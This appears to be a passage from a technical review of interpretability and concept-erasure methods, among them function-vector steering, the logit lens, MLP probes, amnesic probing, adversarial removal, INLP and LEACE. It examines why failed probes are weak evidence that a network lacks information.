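So even if a failed probe proved that a vector contains no information about the answer, the vector could still affect the answer. Here the first vector determines whether the later layers keep or reverse the value at the other token. A probe for x₁ would succeed immediately, but the experimenter has to know to look for x₁ instead of the answer.

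Function vectors have a similar role in language models. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made them for 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving the past tense of a verb. To make each vector, he gave a model 15 questions, each with five solved examples of the task, and averaged the vectors at the last token. He then subtracted the average for the same questions without examples. Adding the resulting function vector to the last token's vector in a new prompt steers the model towards the task. He tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

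Nadaf compared the logit lens with steering. The lens multiplies a vector from an intermediate layer by the model's output matrix as if it were the final vector. He counted the lens as successful if, at its best layer, the right answer was among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time. He expected to find tasks on which the lens succeeded but steering failed. That happened in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In 10, steering worked and the lens failed.

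In the most striking example, the base version of Llama named the right capital 88% of the time after steering with the best of eight prompt templates, and 66.5% of the time on average. The lens was never right more than 5.6% of the time, but it was applied to vectors from prompts without steering, on which the model gave the right capital only 8% of the time. The lens failed because the model was not about to name the capital. Its failure predicts reasonably well what the model does without steering, but is a poor guide to what the model can do once something starts the right computation.

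The function vector can't contain the capital either, because Nadaf adds the same vector for every country. When he applied the lens to the function vectors, the top 50 tokens were mostly unrelated fragments. On average, at most 3.5% of those tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. He concludes that function vectors encode instructions, which the later layers carry out using the rest of the prompt.

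The two scores also measure success differently. Steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the generated text, which is up to five tokens long for most tasks. The lens succeeds only if it ranks the answer's first token highly as the next token. For the task of giving a word's first letter, any match within three generated tokens counts, so a model can succeed by accident. These differences in scoring may explain part of the gap, including the case where steering reached 96% and the lens 4.7%.

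### Trying a stronger probe

The logit lens applies a matrix made for the last layer to every layer, so it can miss an answer that an earlier layer encodes differently. Nadaf therefore trained MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units on the same unsteered vectors and tested them on questions not used in training. As a control, he trained identical probes on shuffled answers. He counted a probe as successful if it ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens at least 10% of the time and beat the control by at least 5 points.

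The MLP probes succeeded in 5 of the 10 combinations where the lens had failed. The table shows two of these successes and three of the failures, including two for naming an object's colour.

| Model and task | After steering | Logit lens | MLP probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, capital | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, first letter | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
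| Mistral 7B Instruct, synonym | 44% | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, object colour | 90% | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, object colour | 88% | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% |

For object colour, the probe scored high, but the control matched or exceeded it on all six models. The answers include only about eight colours, so a probe allowed ten guesses can list nearly all of them without using the vector. Its high score is therefore no evidence that the vectors encode the colour of a particular object, and Nadaf rightly rejects these results as false positives.

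He goes further and describes the object-colour cases as invisible to every decoder he tried, but the test could hardly have shown anything else. The control scored 98.5%, so even a perfect probe would have beaten it by only 1.5 points, short of the required 5. A perfect probe would also have fallen short on two of the other five models. Counting only the probe's first guess would have allowed a larger difference between the scores for the real and shuffled answers.

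The MLP probe's failures on other tasks need similar caution. On the capital task, it scored zero on the base version of Gemma, where the logit lens scored 93.3%, so the information was clearly there. Each capital belongs to one country, so most of the right answers for the test countries never appeared as labels in training. The probe has to learn a separate output for each token, so it had little chance of producing them. The logit lens doesn't have this problem because its output matrix already covers the whole vocabulary. The probe probably has the same problem with synonyms. Nadaf acknowledges that a larger or differently designed probe might succeed where his did not.

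Nadaf also applied the lens after steering. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the right colour went from 1.2% to 91.8%, so the later layers had converted the answer into a form that the output matrix could decode. In the base version of Llama, the right capital never passed 7.8% at any layer, even though steering worked. He proposes that steering works through different mechanisms in the two model families. The difference in scoring could also explain the gap, because a model that outputs another word before the capital would pass his steering test but fail the lens.

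### Information that the model doesn't need

Probes can also succeed on information that does not help with the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one experiment, they kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help the network distinguish the three answers. They made similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

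They trained sentence encoders on these datasets and on equally large samples of the original data, then used an MLP probe to look for the property. The results below are for a recurrent encoder that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Held fixed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% |
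| Object singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probe could predict each property almost equally well whether or not the training task required it. Much of the information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Pre-trained embeddings don't account for everything, though. In synthetic tests, Ravichander and colleagues added a property to the data as random noise, unrelated to the task, and probes still recovered it well above chance. Training rewards a network for keeping information the task requires, but often puts little pressure on it to remove other information.

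These experiments show that a network can encode a property without needing it for its task, but not that the property has no influence on the output. An encoder trained only on the past tense might still react to a present-tense verb. Testing for such influence requires changing the information inside the network.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) did this in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property on BERT's vectors and then removed the direction that the probe used. For a two-way probe with weight vector w, this means replacing each vector r with

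r′ = r − (w·r / w·w) w,

which makes w·r′ zero for every input. They trained a new probe on the altered vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated this until linear probes could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and measured how often its top prediction was still the right word. Removing any direction can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

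In one setting, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was 94%. After Elazar and colleagues removed the directions encoding coarse part-of-speech categories, accuracy fell to about 62%. Removing equally many random directions left it at about 90%. The output layer therefore depended far more on the removed directions than on random ones, which is good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information, although the removed directions may have carried other information as well.

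By contrast, BERT's accuracy at predicting words stayed at about 94% when Elazar and colleagues removed information about where phrases end. The original probe could read this information with about 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Across the properties they tested, the original probe's accuracy was not a good guide to how much removing a property would reduce BERT's accuracy.

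The procedure altered the vectors until linear probes failed for both properties. BERT then lost about a third of its correct predictions in one case and almost none in the other. The probes failed in both cases, so the difference could be found only by running the rest of the model on the altered vectors.

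## Failed probes as evidence that information was removed

Researchers may remove a property from a network's representations to test whether the network uses it, as in amnesic probing, or to keep later systems from using it. For example, a company that screens job applications may want vectors with no information about an applicant's gender or race. The wording of an application can reveal these even if the applicant doesn't mention them. The usual evidence that the removal worked is a probe that fails on the altered vectors.

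Researchers trying to remove information about a property want the probe to fail, so when it does, they have less reason to try another than researchers looking for that property do.

### Training an encoder against a classifier

Adversarial removal trains three networks together. An encoder turns each text into a vector. A task classifier reads the vector and predicts the label that the application needs, such as whether the text is positive. An adversary reads the same vector and predicts the protected attribute, such as the author's race. Each training step works as follows:

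1. The encoder computes vectors for a batch of texts, and both classifiers make their predictions.
2. The task classifier and the adversary each adjust their weights to lower their own loss.
3. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower

task loss − λ × adversary's loss,

where λ sets how strongly the encoder works against the adversary. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary does this in a single pass. It leaves the vector unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. If training goes well, the task classifier becomes accurate while the adversary falls to chance.

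Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked whether the adversary's failure meant the information was gone. They trained recurrent encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that guessing the protected attribute would give 50% accuracy. After training, they froze each encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and learned from the same tweets.

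| Task and protected attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversaries' accuracies ended within four points of 50%, but the attackers beat chance in all four cases. For gender, adversarial training lowered the attacker's accuracy by only 1.6 points. The attacker for sentiment and race was even more accurate on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, reaching 59.7%.

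Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, larger values of λ and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy for sentiment and race to 54.8%, but ten made it impossible to train the model on the main task. None of these changes removed the attribute completely.

### Why the adversary's failure misled

Like any probe's loss, the adversary's loss depends on both the information in the vectors and the adversary's errors. The encoder can therefore raise the loss by removing information or by causing the adversary to decode it incorrectly.

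For example, suppose one entry of the vector is +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and the adversary predicts A when the entry is positive. If the encoder reverses the sign, the adversary is wrong about every text. The adversary then learns the new rule, and the encoder reverses the sign again. Averaged over training, the adversary may be right half the time, even though the entry always determines the group. An attacker trained on the frozen vectors would quickly reach 100% accuracy.

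In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem with a loss that penalised the probability the adversary assigned to the correct group. When there were only two groups, the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the wrong one, and a new probe could still recover the attribute.

This probably isn't the whole explanation for Elazar and Goldberg's results. They also tried restarting the adversary every few epochs, and training it for several epochs while the encoder stayed fixed, but neither helped. Information remained even in the vectors of the encoder's training tweets. Attackers trained on 90% of those tweets scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on the other 10%, so the encoder hadn't merely overfitted. Some of the remaining information may come from rare words, which appear in too few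 training examples for the encoder to learn to hide their association with one group.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues questioned how much the attackers' success mattered. They repeated the gender and age experiments and applied the attackers to new texts without retraining them. After adversarial training, the attackers scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age on tweets by new authors from the original collection. On other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews, most scores were close to 50%. They concluded that the attackers relied on correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions elsewhere.

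But this conclusion also relies on failed probes. If an attacker trained on tweets fails on hotel reviews, its rule doesn't transfer, but a new attacker trained on vectors of the reviews might still succeed. Attackers also scored close to 50% on most of the other collections when the encoders had no adversarial training, so the test could hardly have shown whether adversarial training helped. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't contradict the original finding that adversarial training can fail to remove an attribute.

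### Scrubbing measured by description length

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also measured description length, which reflects how hard the attribute is to learn as well as the final score. Their method, Adversarial Scrubber, adds a small network after BERT and trains both to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible. They then trained new probes on the resulting vectors. The table compares these vectors with those from a BERT model fine-tuned only on the main task. F1 combines precision and recall, and random guessing scores 50.

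| Attribute and texts | F1, fine-tuned | F1, scrubbed | Description length, fine-tuned | Description length, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, tweets | 81.7 | 58.2 | 176.2 | 290.6 |
| Gender, tweets | 68.6 | 48.6 | 267.6 | 313.9 |
| Age, tweets | 59.0 | 50.5 | 295.4 | 315.1 |
| Gender, biographies | 62.3 | 57.1 | 448.9 | 449.5 |

By both measures, scrubbing seems to have made race much harder to extract. For gender in the biographies, F1 fell by five points and description length barely changed. Most of the change had come earlier, when ordinary fine-tuning to predict occupations lowered F1 from 99.2 to 62.3 and raised description length from 27.6 to 448.9.

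The description lengths are suspiciously high. If they are in kilobits, as in Voita and Titov's tables, sending the 160,000 balanced gender labels for the tweets took 314 kilobits with the scrubbed vectors, but would take only 160 without any vectors. The probes, which used a software library's default settings, must have overfitted and made many confident mistakes. A better-regularised probe might have extracted more from the same vectors, so these figures don't show how much information remained.

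### Iterative nullspace projection

Another approach edits the encoder's output vectors without changing the encoder. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly removes the directions that linear probes use. Elazar and colleagues later used INLP for amnesic probing. If W is a probe's weight matrix, its nullspace is the set of vectors r for which Wr = 0. Projecting every vector onto the nullspace makes the input to the probe's softmax the same for every text.

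Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is certain to disable each probe whose direction it removes, but the evidence that no other linear probe could succeed is just that the last ones trained failed. INLP often needs many rounds because linear probes can all fail only once the class means are equal, and the direction a probe learns usually differs from the direction between those means. If the two directions are 60° apart, removing the probe's direction leaves 87% of the difference between the means.

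*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) instead removes the direction between the class means. This single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the rest of the vectors less.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. They selected the 7,500 most "male" and 7,500 most "female" words by their position along the direction between "he" and "she", so a linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

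### What LEACE subtracts

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the class means equal in one step while changing the vectors as little as possible. For a two-way property, let d be the difference between the class means, μ the mean of all the vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. The formula in *LEACE* then reduces to

r′ = r − s(r) d, where s(r) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d.

LEACE subtracts s(r)d from each vector r, where the score s(r) is a rescaled output of the best linear probe under squared error. If a share p of the cases belong to class 1, the average score is 1 − p in class 1 and −p in class 0, so the subtraction moves both class means to μ.

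For example, suppose a vector has two entries with variances 2 and 1 and a covariance of 0.5. The classes are equally common, the overall means are zero, and the class means differ by 2 in the first entry only. The simplest way to remove this difference is to set the first entry to zero, which changes the vectors by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the first entry with its best linear prediction from the second, which is half the second entry. This reduces the average squared distance to 1.75.

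The difference between how much LEACE and INLP remove can be much larger in real networks. When Belrose and colleagues tried to remove information about 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, LEACE reduced the number of independent directions in the vectors by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the categories better than always guessing the most common one.

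By the equal-means theorem, no linear probe trained with a convex loss can beat a constant guess on the edited vectors. This holds exactly for the data used to compute the means, but new data have slightly different means. Suppose each vector has 768 independent entries with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the class means are one standard deviation apart in one direction. A linear probe can reach 69% accuracy before the edit. If we fit LEACE on 1,000 examples of each class, a probe trained on plenty of new data can still reach about 65%. With 100,000 examples of each class, it can reach only about 52%.

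The guarantee also applies only to the edited vectors. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove a measure of spatial extent from the output of one block of a network. On held-out data, the R² of a newly trained linear probe dropped from 0.903 to about zero. But after the next attention sub-layer, a linear probe could read the measure nearly as well as without the edit. The probes read an average over tokens, and LEACE's guarantee covered only this average, so the individual token vectors may have retained information that the network could use. The study doesn't establish whether the network recomputed the original representation or formed a different one.

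Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each erasure to vectors that the earlier erasures have already changed. Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An alternative method that doesn't adjust for correlations between the vectors' entries raised the loss to 3.24 bits per byte. If they had used only that method, they would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

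### Erasing what nonlinear probes can read

LEACE gives two texts the same vector only if their original vectors differed by an exact multiple of d. This should be very rare, so nearly every edited vector still identifies its text, and with it whatever the text reveals about its author. LEACE therefore stops linear probes from recovering the attribute but removes little, if any, of the information.

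Several methods also try to make nonlinear probes fail. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear probe with a neural network and moves each vector towards that network's decision boundary. Kernel methods compute many nonlinear features of the vectors and apply linear erasure to those features. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) matches the distributions of the classes and reduces the number of dimensions. Probe accuracy in its experiments fell nearly to chance when few dimensions remained, but discarding so many can also remove useful information.

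Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested five earlier erasure methods, including INLP and Adversarial Scrubber. After each method was applied, they used several nonlinear classifiers to predict the attribute it was meant to remove, and recorded the highest accuracy any classifier reached. On fine-tuned BERT vectors, even with the best erasure method, accuracy was 12 to 14 points above chance across three datasets. Without fine-tuning or task labels, accuracy was still 8 to 12 points above chance.

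Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the vector and functions of the attribute. For suitable families of functions, it is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent, in which case no probe could succeed. In the experiments, the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers at predicting the attribute fell close to chance. Task accuracy fell by varying amounts, but only slightly on one set of vectors from a DeepSeek model when Obliviator also used the task labels.

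Akbari and colleagues say that Obliviator guards against nonlinear adversaries, but the theorem requires HSIC to be exactly zero over the whole distribution, and Obliviator only reduces an estimate of it from a sample. The experiments therefore show only that the classifiers the researchers trained failed. The same limitation applies to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which derives protection against all nonlinear probes from two conditions. The edited vector must be independent of the attribute, and a decoder that receives both must be able to reconstruct the original vector. In practice, training can only approximate independence.

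Unlike an experiment, which covers only the probes tried, a guarantee covers every probe in a stated family. LEACE guarantees that every linear probe will fail under its stated conditions, but this guarantee doesn't extend to MLPs. If ten MLPs fail on vectors edited by another method, an eleventh with a different size or training procedure may succeed, as Elazar and Goldberg's attackers did. Tests of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, have the same problem.

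Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can protect against every nonlinear probe without damaging the vectors, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. They suspect that erasing a property is at least as hard as extracting it, and a vector could in principle contain the property in encrypted form.

### When linear removal is enough

LEACE is sufficient for some linear uses of the vectors. Suppose the company fits a linear regression that gives each applicant a score. On the data used for the erasure, men and women will have the same average score, whatever weights the regression learns.

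This can change once the company turns the scores into decisions. In the earlier mirror-image example, the two classes have equal means, so LEACE would leave the values unchanged. But if the company accepts everyone with a positive value, it will accept 75% of class A and 25% of class B. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise notes that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the class means are equal. In this example the AUROC would be 0.56, and an uninformative score would have 0.5.

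*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that a linear classifier's yes-or-no decisions can't reveal a two-way attribute under certain assumptions. One is that no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the edited vectors, even when it makes yes-or-no decisions. This condition is stronger than equal means, and the mirror-image classes violate it.

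Linear removal can fail completely when a classifier has more than two possible outputs. In the earlier product example, both groups have a mean of zero, but a linear classifier with four outputs can still identify each of the four points if the weights for each output are the coordinates of the matching point. The classifier's output then determines the attribute. If the four outputs were occupations, anyone who saw the predicted occupation would know the person's group.

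Choosing the highest of several outputs is not a linear operation, even though each comparison between two of them is. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell point out that earlier work, including amnesic probing, overlooked this by assuming that a linear output layer couldn't recover a linearly erased property. A language model's output layer chooses among thousands of tokens, so linearly erasing a property doesn't guarantee that the choice is independent of it.

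Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, and a linear classifier predicted each person's profession. They measured bias as the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women and men in the same profession. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 with the original classifier. When they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

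One possible reason is that erasure over a whole dataset can leave an attribute readable within parts of it. Suppose that women average higher than men on some entry of the vector among nurses, but lower among surgeons. These differences can cancel, so a linear probe trained on everyone fails while separate probes for nurses and surgeons succeed. *Null It Out* therefore trains each INLP probe on one randomly chosen profession. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests its edited vectors with an MLP and with separate linear probes for each task label.
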